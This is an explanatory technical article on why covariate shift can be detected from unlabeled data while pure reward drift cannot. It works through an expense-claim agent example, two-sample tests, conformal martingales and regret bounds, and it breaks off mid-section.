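# Why covariate shift is visible without feedback and reward drift is not

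## What are covariate shift and reward drift?

Covariate shift and reward drift are two ways in which the world can come to differ from what a machine-learning system learned about it. Under covariate shift, the system meets a different mix of situations, but the right response to each situation stays the same. Under reward drift, the people the system serves come to want different responses, even if the situations haven't changed.

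The term covariate shift comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input variable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Changes in what people want are harder to fit into current practice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques for aligning AI systems with human preferences model those preferences as one fixed function, even though they change.

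### An agent that pays for its feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state (here, whatever it sees before it acts), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that state. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. In the textbook version, the agent automatically sees its reward after every action. This fits a video game with a score reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a person has to look at what the agent did and judge it.

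Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, imagine a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but the doctors' evaluation costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny, so it is unclear whether another evaluation is worth the money. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, find the same imbalance in training language models, which easily produce billions of words or word fragments, while reliable human feedback on them remains expensive.

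Active reinforcement learning writes this price into the problem. At each step, as Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, set it up, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to observe the reward. Observing costs a fixed amount c > 0, and the agent's aim is to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Schulze and Evans write the return over T steps as

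$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big( R(s_t, a_t) - i_t\, c \big)$$

where s is the state, a the action, and i equals 1 on the steps where the agent pays to look and 0 on the others. The switch i multiplies only the cost. The reward R enters the sum either way, so an agent that has stopped looking goes on gaining or losing reward without knowing it.

Krueger and colleagues note that the agent incurs a query cost to observe rewards, but not to learn how states follow from its actions. This asymmetry explains most of the differences between covariate shift and reward drift.

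A theory's assumptions about unobserved rewards also matter. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) extends active reinforcement learning to settings where the agent sometimes cannot observe rewards at all. In its example, a human supervisor leaves and the agent sees no more rewards, but the task is the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards as before. Reward drift happens when this assumption fails and the supervisor returns with a different view of what to reward.

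### An expense desk in two worlds

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 expense claims a day for a company. The state x is the claim as the employee filed it. The action is to approve or refuse the claim. The reward is 1 if the decision matches what the agent's manager wants, and 0 otherwise.

The manager is also the agent's mentor, the person who answers its queries. A query is a request for feedback on one case. Here, the agent shows the manager a claim, and the manager gives an answer y, either "approve" or "refuse". The cost c is the manager's time. 10% of the answers are slips, the opposite of what the manager wants.

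Taxi fares make up 5% of the claims, or 50 a day. The manager approves of taxis, and the agent has learned as much. Now consider two continuations:

- In world A the taxi share rises to 15%, or 150 claims a day. The rule stays: taxis are fine.
- In world B the taxi share stays at 5%, but on day 100 the manager decides that taxis should be refused. The manager does not announce it, and employees go on filing the same claims.

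One identity from probability theory separates the two. The joint distribution of claims and answers, P(x,y), always factors into two parts:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) says how often each kind of claim comes in. P(y|x) says how often the manager, on seeing claim x, would give answer y. For taxi fares the numbers are these:

| | P(taxi) | P(approve \| taxi) | P(taxi, approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
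| Before any change | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| World A | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| World B, from day 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed, as in world A. Reward drift is a change in P(y|x) over states the agent already knew, caused by a change in what the mentor wants. World B is a case of *pure* reward drift, where the states the agent observes and how they follow from its actions both stay the same.

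The clause about what the mentor wants is needed because P(y|x) can also change when the mentor's wants do not. If the manager grew tired and the slip rate doubled to 20%, the approval rate for taxis would fall from 90% to 80%, even though the manager still wanted the same things. In the example, the slip rate stays at 10% throughout, so a change in how the manager answers a given kind of claim does mean that the reward has changed.

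An agent that keeps approving taxis makes no new mistakes in world A. In world B it makes 50 a day, 5% of its decisions, so after 30 days it has wrongly paid 1,500 fares. The reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action at the time is called regret.

Covariate shift does little harm in World A, because the rule the agent learned for taxis was right. It does harm when the new mix contains many cases on which the agent had learned little. Even so, covariate shift and reward drift call for different remedies. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining when P(y|x) has changed, and reweighting or recalibration when only P(x) has. Oda also measured the effect of choosing the wrong remedy on artificial data streams. Where only the inputs had moved, a policy of always retraining used 2,000 labels (pieces of feedback, in this report's terms) to raise accuracy from 0.894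 to 0.896. On one stream where the rule itself had changed, accuracy was 0.604 with no adaptation and 0.862 with retraining.

World B is also simpler than real life because its change is sudden. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines gradual drift as a change in which the old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes a growing share. For example, a manager might refuse an occasional taxi in March and most taxis by June.

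Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. They compare eight possible ways to decide which request the assistant should obey and find flaws in all of them. This question is harder than the one at the expense desk, where the manager has the authority to set the rule and the manager's current decision counts.

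### Other names and near neighbours

Researchers who study data streams (data that arrive continuously, such as sensor readings or news) call a change in P(x) *virtual drift* and a change in P(y|x) *real drift*. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates real drift with a reader of property news who is looking for an apartment. At first, articles about dwelling houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. Then the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, and the relevance flips while the articles stay the same, as in world B.

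The terminology is inconsistent. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings that earlier authors gave to "virtual drift", and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, report that "concept drift" sometimes covers every change in the data and sometimes only real drift. "Covariate shift" and "reward drift" are less ambiguous. Reward drift is also narrower than real drift, because P(y|x) can change without any change in what people want.

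Label shift is the case most likely to cause confusion. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each label, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays fixed. In the paper's example, more people have pneumonia during an epidemic, but the disease produces the same symptoms. A patient with a cough may therefore be much more likely to have pneumonia during the epidemic than before it.

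The expense desk could see something similar with fraud. Suppose half of all fraudulent claims have a suspiciously round total, against 5% of honest ones. If fraud rises from 1% of claims to 5%, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a round-total claim is fraudulent rises from about 9% to about 34%. So P(y|x) has changed, and the agent should treat round totals with more suspicion. But the manager still wants to pay honest claims and refuse fraudulent ones. The change is also visible in the states, because the share of claims with round totals rises from about 5.5% to 7.3%.

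Telling label shift from covariate shift requires some knowledge of causes, because data alone cannot distinguish them under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. As a rule of thumb, the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

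The environment's dynamics, meaning how the next state follows from the current state and the action, can change too. For instance, employees might start resubmitting refused claims under another category. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests roughly this kind of change. Web agents attempt 355 tasks on three websites where page layouts and navigation change or pop-ups block the agent's clicks, while each task's goal and success criteria stay fixed.

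Their accompanying theory keeps two separate tallies of change from one episode k to the next:

$$\Delta_r = \max \left| r^{(k+1)} - r^{(k)} \right|, \qquad \Delta_p = \max \left\| P^{(k+1)} - P^{(k)} \right\|_1$$

Here r is the reward function, P is the distribution over next states, and each maximum is over all states and actions (and steps within the episode). *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) already used separate budgets for the two kinds of variation. On day 100 in world B, the reward for approving a taxi fare drops from 1 to 0, so Δ_r is 1, the largest value possible at this desk, and Δ_p is 0.

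### The appeal of asking only about new cases

The manager cannot read 1,000 claims a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The designer therefore looks for a rule that picks out the claims worth asking the manager about. The obvious candidate is a novelty detector, which flags a state as unlike those the agent has seen or asked about before.

The crudest version is a counter, which Schulze and Evans test as the First-N heuristic. The agent queries each combination of state and action on its first N visits and then stops. Suppose N = 25 and all taxi fares count as one state. The agent asks about the first 25 taxi fares it approves, which is half a day's supply, and two or three of the answers are slips. It then follows the majority answer and stops asking the manager about taxi fares. The chance that slips outnumber correct answers is below one in a million.

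There is also a reasonable argument that an agent *should* stop asking. Krueger and colleagues consider a multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem without states in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average payoffs. They show that the best strategy is to query for some number of steps and then never again. If the agent skips a query because it is not worth making now, then at the next step the agent knows exactly as much as before and has less time left to use an answer, so the value of asking can only have gone down.

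The argument is sound, but it assumes that each option's rewards come from a distribution that does not change over time. Krueger and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of the problem, and World B violates it. On day 100, what the agent learned about taxis in its first week is out of date, and a question that would have wasted the manager's time on day 99 is now worth asking.

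In world A, the designer's rule does well. Taxis are familiar and the old answer still holds, so silence is correct. Anyone who counts claims by category will see the jump from about 50 to about 150 on the first day. In world B, the taxi fares on day 100 look just like those on day 99, so a novelty detector has nothing to flag.

Why can an agent detect a change in the cases from data it already has, but detect a change in what people want, taken alone, only if it asks again or someone speaks up? If every question takes a person's time, how much of that time should go to cases the agent believes it already understands?

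## How does unlabeled monitoring catch covariate shift, and how well?

Unlabeled monitoring tracks the states and the model's outputs on them without collecting feedback. It catches covariate shift by comparing a sample of recent states with one from an earlier period when the system worked well. If the samples differ by more than chance would explain, the monitor raises an alarm.

The daily taxi count at the expense desk is one such comparison. When each of 1,000 claims has a 5% chance of being a taxi fare, the count has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 6.9 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). The jump to 150 in world A is more than 14 standard deviations, so one day of data is enough to detect the shift.

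A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the taxi share rises from 5% to 6%, the count goes up by 10 on an average day, or 1.45 standard deviations, and chance alone produces a day like that roughly once in twelve. Over d days, the total excess grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with √d. The rise therefore amounts to 1.45√d standard deviations, which passes four on the eighth day. Chance alone exceeds four standard deviations about once in 30,000 checks, so the manager could check every day without many false alarms.

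This calculation assumes that someone knew to count taxis and began counting on the day the rise started. In practice, the people running a monitor rarely know what to count or when a shift will start.

### Tests that compare two samples

Suppose the monitor watches the amount of each claim instead. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for single features like this one. For every amount z, the monitor computes the share of old claims at or below z, F_old(z), and the same share for new claims, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

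$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

If 70% of the old claims but only 60% of the new ones are for £40 or less, the gap is at least 0.10. With 1,000 claims in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the monitor would report a change.

With K features, the monitor can run K such tests, each at significance level α/K, to keep the overall false-alarm rate below α. These tests still miss changes in how the features combine. For example, employees might take as many taxis and file as many weekend claims as before, but start taking their taxis at weekends. Each feature would look the same on its own. Hinder and colleagues note that people can hardly see a change that affects only correlations without help from a machine.

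A kernel distance compares whole claims. A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity score, close to 1 when two claims are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. The squared distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different claims. If nothing has changed, an old claim resembles a new claim as much as it resembles another old claim, and the terms cancel apart from noise. To find out how much noise to expect, the monitor shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle.

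The other common approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) tags the old cases 0 and the new cases 1, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. It then trains a classifier on one part, measures its accuracy on the other, and calculates how likely that accuracy would be by chance. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance.

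In world A, suppose we sample 1,000 claims from before the change and 1,000 from after it. We train a classifier on half of them to tell old claims from new, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If it uses only the category, its best strategy is to label taxi fares "new" and everything else "old". This correctly labels 15% of the new claims and 95% of the old ones, or 55% overall. Coin-flip accuracy on 1,000 claims has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so 55% is about three standard deviations above chance. Counting taxi fares put the same change at 14 standard deviations, because that method used a known baseline, needed no claims for training and tracked the right category from the start.

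Hinder and colleagues attach a time stamp T to every observation X and prove that the distribution of X does not drift if and only if X and T are statistically independent. Covariate shift is therefore a dependence between state and time, and the classifier test detects it when the classifier can predict a claim's period better than chance.

Some tests will find any such dependence with enough data. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that the MMD is a true metric for a class of kernels called characteristic, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes the resulting test as universally consistent, meaning that its chance of detecting any difference between the two distributions approaches 1 as the samples grow. Covariate shift is visible without feedback in this sense, though the theorem doesn't limit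 how much data it will take to detect a particular shift.

### How many cases it takes

Rabanser and colleagues measured this on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, or removed some of the images of one class, and then gave each test between 10 and 10,000 of the new images. The best method overall did not look at the pixels. It fed the images to an already trained classifier and compared the classifier's output probabilities, one class at a time. It detected the following shares of the shifts:

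| New images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shifts | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium shifts | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |

Removing images from one class was the shift most like world A, because it changes the mix of images without altering the ones that remain. The same method detected this shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

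Kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 images, the kernel test detected 28% of shifts on raw pixels and 43% after a neural network had compressed each image to 32 numbers. But compression can also hide shifts, because it gives many different inputs the same compressed value. A monitor that tracked only the expense agent's decisions would miss a change from hotel bills to taxi fares if the agent approved both.

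Novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, judge cases one at a time. In world A they should flag none of the 150 taxi fares, even though the day's total is wildly abnormal. A two-sample test would catch that total but can miss a single unusual case, since one claim in a foreign script among 1,000 normal ones barely moves the average similarity. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect only a tenth of the cases.

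Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples from a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the designers planned for. The training data may also contain too few pictures of a rare European sign, even though it is within that domain. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers set up training. If the training data contain plenty of pictures of that sign, a detector that compares inputs with the training data will pass it as familiar. These limits also matter when designers use novelty detectors to decide when an agent should ask a question.

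### Monitoring all the time

A two-sample test has a fixed chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. At the usual 5%, an expense desk that ran a separate test on each of 250 working days would expect 12 or 13 false alarms a year. Repeatedly checking accumulating data causes a related problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes/no outcomes whose rate never changed and calculated a confidence bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data came in, the share of streams on which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the error allowance among all the checks restores the guarantee, but makes the bound much looser and real changes harder to detect.

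A conformal test martingale avoids the problem by keeping a single running account of the evidence. The account is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the new cases differ from the old ones. (A martingale is a quantity like wealth in a fair game: its expected value after the next bet equals its value now.) At the expense desk it works like this:

1. Reduce each claim to one number, its score. The amount will do.
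2. Rank the new claim against a reference set of old ones. Its rank p is the share of reference claims with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet against that uniform spread by multiplying the wealth by 1 + η(p − ½). The gambler chooses η, a number between −2 and 2, before seeing the claim. If nothing has changed, p averages ½ and the bet is fair.
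4. Raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Ville's inequality guarantees that a gambler in a fair game has at most an α chance of *ever* multiplying their starting money by 1/α. If the account starts at £1 and α is 5%, the alarm sounds at £20, and the manager can check the account after every claim without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

If claims became larger, so that every new one ranked at 0.7, a gambler with η = 1 would gain 20% per claim and pass £20 on the 17th. Real ranks vary, so the growth is slower. A gambler who suspects that taxi fares have become more common can bet on that directly. The bet triples the gambler's wealth when a taxi fare arrives and multiplies it by 0.895 otherwise. It is fair if taxis make up 5% of claims, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. At the 15% share in world A, the wealth typically grows by about 7% per claim and reaches £20 after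 about 43 claims, during the first morning.

*Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) studies a stream of yes/no observations in which the rate of yeses changes at an unknown point. It found that existing conformal martingales worked well in simple versions of this problem but could be made much more efficient.

### When new cases leak into the reference set

In the standard method, each new claim joins the reference set after the gambler has bet on it. This keeps the game fair but makes the alarm less sensitive. After ten days at a 5% taxi share and ten more at 15%, the reference set is 10% taxis, so the new claims look much less unusual.

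In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) introduced a change at step 300 of a stream and plotted the average rank. It jumped, then fell back towards 0.5 as the changed cases filled the reference set. They call this test-time contamination. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% and came after only 100 ordinary observations. They detected it in only a small fraction of their 50 runs.

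The remedy of Shaer and colleagues is to freeze the reference set. This creates another problem, because a frozen sample always differs a little from the population it came from. If it happened to contain too many small claims, ordinary new claims would rank high forever and the gambler would get rich without any shift. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge the gambler a fee on every bet. Leaving out a scaling constant, the wealth now grows by the factor

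$$1 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}) - |\eta|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the size of the reference set and δ is the accepted chance that the fee is too low. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, as in their simulations, ε is about 0.039. The gambler can profit only if the average rank moves away from ½ by more than that.

At the expense desk, the fee is large enough to hide small shifts. If taxi fares score 1 and all other claims score 0, a rise in the taxi share from 5% to 15% moves the average rank by 0.05, which is just enough to cover the fee. A rise to 6% moves it by only 0.005, so a gambler who bets on the average rank would never make money, however long the stream. To bring the fee below 0.005, the desk would need about 60,000 reference claims, or two months' worth.

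In tests on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, the frozen version beat the growing one once the reference set held about 500 images. With 100 it was too cautious. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to drop the fee. A reference set of n scores divides the number line into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the chance that new case number t falls in slot j is exactly

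$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where N_j counts the earlier new cases in that slot. The gambler can therefore play at the correct odds even though every case faces the same frozen sample. With only 50 clean images for reference and a stream of badly corrupted ones, this method caught 80% of the shifts within 20 images, against 94 for the method with the fee. With 20 reference images it needed 28, while the method with the fee did not reach 80% within 5,000.

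Kuang and Xia also prove that a small frozen reference set limits how well any method can detect a shift. An endless stream of new data reveals the new distribution perfectly but adds no information about the old one. By their formula for bell-shaped data, with 20 reference cases and a shift of half a standard deviation, a monitor that keeps its false-alarm probability at 5% for every possible distribution has at most a 72% chance of ever detecting the shift.

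A shift can also go undetected because of how cases are scored. Suppose very small and very large claims both become more common. The high and low ranks cancel, and the average rank stays at ½. On three symmetric shifts like this, the methods that bet on the average rank had detected almost nothing after 1,000 observations. When Kuang and Xia instead scored each case by its distance from the middle, they detected nearly all of them. A designer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can split the gambler's money between the two scores, which delays detection slightly.

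### Shifts at unknown times

Most systems run normally for a long time before anything changes. During that time the gambler has no shift to exploit, so small bets lose money to the fee, and the gambler has to win it back before the alarm can sound. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect for a shift of one standard deviation. The method of Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately, and 216 when it came after 4,000 ordinary observations.

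Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds its share as cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the shift still has its full share. With this method, the delay on simulated data grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the quiet period became about 2.7 times longer. On the corrupted photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method.

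Some growth in the detection delay is unavoidable. To keep a monitor's lifetime chance of a false alarm below 5%, the designer has to spread that 5% over every day on which a shift might begin, with later days getting smaller shares. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period, even for a monitor that knows the old and new distributions in advance.

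Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, reach a similar answer for monitors that learn both distributions as they go. They show that the standard conformal method can have a delay proportional to the length T of the quiet period, and they construct one whose delay is, to leading order,

$$\frac{\ln T}{\text{KL}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different the new distribution is from the old. It equals the average growth in log wealth per case for a gambler who knows both distributions. It is about 0.07 for the jump in world A and about 0.001 for a rise from 5% to 6%. After 100 quiet days, or 100,000 claims, the formula gives a delay of about 164 claims for the jump and about 12 days for the small rise. A company that can tolerate occasional false alarms can detect the shift sooner, because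 the delay then depends on how often it accepts false alarms and not on T.

These delays are short enough for many uses. A company that starts with a good reference set and a sensible score should detect a sizeable covariate shift quickly, without collecting any feedback.

### Alarms about harmless changes

In world A, every method above will eventually raise an alarm, even though the agent's rule for taxis is still right. The alarm is correct that P(x) has changed, but we can't infer from it whether the agent now makes more mistakes.

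More data make this worse, since a large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant. A company with 100,000 claims a day would detect a rise in the taxi share from 5% to 5.1%, which hardly anyone would care about, in the same eight days that the smaller desk needs to detect a rise to 6%.

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as random samples from one collection. The cause was the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training set. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but they judged it harmless. They also split COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, so that the old sample showed one side of each object and the new sample showed the other. The tests detected the change easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

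*Retrain or not retrain* proposed using conformal martingales to signal when an algorithm needs retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the signal does not separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Raising the share of one class from 10% to 45% in one simulation hardly affected the classifier's error rate, while raising it from 50% to 85% in another made it much worse. The martingales behaved much the same in both, even though the score used the true answers. Retraining after every alarm can therefore waste a lot of feedback, as it did in Oda's experiment.

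Sorting harmful shifts from harmless ones takes some feedback, though not necessarily much. Methods such as *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) use it to diagnose what kind of shift has occurred. Rabanser and colleagues checked the model's answers only on the cases that their old-versus-new classifier was most confident were new, so they needed labels for just a thousandth to a hundredth of the sample. In world A, nearly all the claims that stood out would be taxi fares, and the manager could resolve the alarm by looking at a dozen of them.

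## Why can unlabeled data not reveal a change in the reward alone?

Unlabeled data cannot reveal pure reward drift because the same data are equally likely with or without it. In world B, the manager starts disapproving of taxi rides on day 100, but employees keep filing the same kinds of claims. A new claim is still equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, so a gambler who bets on the ranks still plays a fair game. A monitor with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore has at least a 95% chance of never raising any alarm, while the company pays for 50 unwanted taxi rides a day.

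### A monitor that only watches

Suppose a monitor reduces n states to a single number S and raises the alarm when S passes a threshold c. S could be a kernel distance, a classifier's accuracy or a gambler's wealth. If the states follow the same distribution before and after the change, so does any number calculated from them:

$$\Pr(S > c \mid \text{reward changed}) = \Pr(S > c \mid \text{reward unchanged}) = \alpha$$

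The monitor's chance of catching the change therefore equals its false-alarm rate α. An expense desk that runs a test with α = 5% every day can expect as many alarms in world B as if the manager had never changed their mind. In world A the chance of detection approaches 1 as claims accumulate, but in world B it stays at 5% however many claims there are.

The agent's own outputs don't help either, because a fixed model's output depends only on the state. The manager's answers from before day 100 also don't help, because they reflect the old rule whether or not the manager later dropped it.

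Unlabeled data cannot reveal even a large change in the reward alone. The manager might start refusing everything they used to approve and approving everything they used to refuse. An agent that had been right about every claim would now be wrong about all of them, but S would still have the same distribution.

Someone may keep the inputs the same on purpose. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while changing the underlying fraud. A monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect this change, just as it can't detect reward drift, because the inputs look the same. The change isn't itself reward drift, since the bank still wants to stop fraud.

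Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a limit that also covers cases where the states do move a little. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: how often a monitor raises the alarm when there has been a change, and how often it stays silent when there hasn't. Guessing scores 50%. The best possible monitor scores at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \delta)$$

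where δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the states, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. If δ is 0.1, no monitor can beat 55%. If δ is 0, none can beat a coin toss.

δ has to cover the whole batch of states together. Suppose taxi fares stayed at 5% of claims but began to arrive in bunches, because employees started saving up a month's fares and filing them at once. Each claim taken alone would look the same as before, yet a monitor could spot the bunching. The equal-power argument therefore needs the whole pattern of claims to stay the same, including how they follow one another.

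### An agent that acts

The expense agent's decisions can affect what happens next, so perhaps it could learn about the manager by experiment. For example, it might refuse a few taxi fares and see what follows.

Write h for the agent's whole history of states, actions, queries and answers, and h_t for the part it has seen when it makes its decision at step t. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing an action and deciding whether to ask. The probability of the history is then

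$$\Pr(h) = P(x_1)\prod_{t} \underbrace{\pi(a_t, i_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)}_{\text{dynamics}}\;\underbrace{P_r(y_t \mid x_t)^{\,i_t}}_{\text{feedback}}$$

As before, i is 1 on steps where the agent asks and 0 on the others. The reward function r appears only in the last factor, which is the probability of the manager's answer. When the agent doesn't ask, the exponent i is 0, so the factor equals 1.

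We can compare world B with a desk where the manager never changes their mind. Through day 99, every factor is the same at both desks. From day 100, the policy factors still match because the agent runs the same program on the same history, and the dynamics factors match by the definition of pure reward drift. Only the manager's answers would differ, and an agent that doesn't ask receives none.

So every history without a question after day 99 has the same probability at both desks. This includes histories in which the agent refuses some taxi fares as an experiment, because the employees react to a refusal in the same way whether or not the manager would have agreed with it.

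The agent's uncertainty is also calculated from its history, so it can't reveal the change. Suppose the agent's first 25 questions about taxis brought 23 approvals and two mistaken rejections. A standard Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives an 89% chance that the manager's next answer will be "approve". The true chance is 90% on day 99 and drops to 10% on day 100, but the agent's estimate stays at 89%. The entropy of its predictions, a common measure of uncertainty, doesn't change either.

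Designers also measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, and treat disagreement between the models as a warning. But if ten models learned from the first week's answers that taxis are fine, all ten will still approve them on day 130, so there will be no disagreement to detect.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests that disagreement between models is the most promising way to catch attackers who don't change the input distribution. That can't work if the models are fixed and the input distribution stays the same, because disagreement is also a function of the states, so Sanderink's bound covers it. A rise in disagreement would mean that the inputs had shifted in a way that the other monitors missed.

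### The price of not asking

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent does best by collecting its rewards without ever taking the penalty for observing them. But if the rewards can change, an agent that never observes them behaves the same whether or not they have changed, so it must do badly in one of the two cases.

Suppose the better of two actions earns Δ more than the worse one, and the change swaps them. Over T rounds, let N be the average number of times the agent picks the action that used to be better. Its expected regret is Δ(T − N) if the reward hasn't changed and ΔN if it has. These add up to ΔT for any value of N, so the larger of the two is at least

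$$\frac{\Delta T}{2}$$

For taxi fares Δ is 1, and in the 30 days from day 100 there are 1,500 of them. An agent that asks nothing can only choose how to divide the risk:

| What the agent does with taxi fares | Mistakes if the manager still approves of taxis | Mistakes if the manager now refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all | 0 | 1,500 |
| Approves 90% at random | 150 | 1,350 |
| Tosses a coin | 750 | 750 |
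| Refuses all | 1,500 | 0 |

Approving every fare is still reasonable if a change is unlikely. If the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that the manager no longer wants taxi fares approved, approving them all leads to 75 mistakes on average, while refusing them all leads to 1,425. But if the manager has changed, the agent will keep making mistakes until it asks or someone tells it.

Kazemipour and colleagues have agents assume the worst about outcomes they can never observe. In one example, an agent chooses between three paths. One leads to gold bars, one to a snake, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see which of the two the third path leads to, so it takes the gold. The expense agent has no option with a known reward. Approving a taxi fare might earn 1 or 0, and so might refusing it, so the worst case is 0 for both.

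*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart. Taxi fares would become such a problem if the manager stopped answering questions on day 99.

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version of the bound. An agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, and its choice determines which actions' losses it sees. If no choice ever reveals some action's loss, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. In the proof, a hidden coin toss sets the unseen loss, and the agent's choices can't depend on how the coin landed. The paper measures regret against the best single action over the whole period. Matching the best action at each moment is harder, so worst-case regret also grows linearly under reward drift.

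If every action's loss is revealed by at least one action, regret grows more slowly than linearly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows like √T or T^(2/3), depending on which actions reveal which losses. Over a million rounds, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, compared with a million for linear regret (each multiplied by some constant). Adding an action that reveals every loss for a fixed penalty, much like a query, puts the problem in the T^(2/3) class. But these slower rates hold only for regret measured against the best single action, so they guarantee less when the best action keeps changing.

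An agent can learn without ever seeing its own reward. In another example from Alon and colleagues, a police officer picks a place to stand each day and earns a reward for each crime prevented there. Criminals run away unnoticed when they see the officer, so the officer never learns how many crimes were prevented. But a report at the end of the day lists the crimes committed everywhere else, which is enough to reduce regret to about √T. The officer's observations depend on the hidden rewards, and pure reward drift rules out that dependence.

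### Two independence claims

Covariate shift makes the state X depend on time, which is what the classifier test picks up. Reward drift breaks a different kind of independence, which involves the manager's answer Y:

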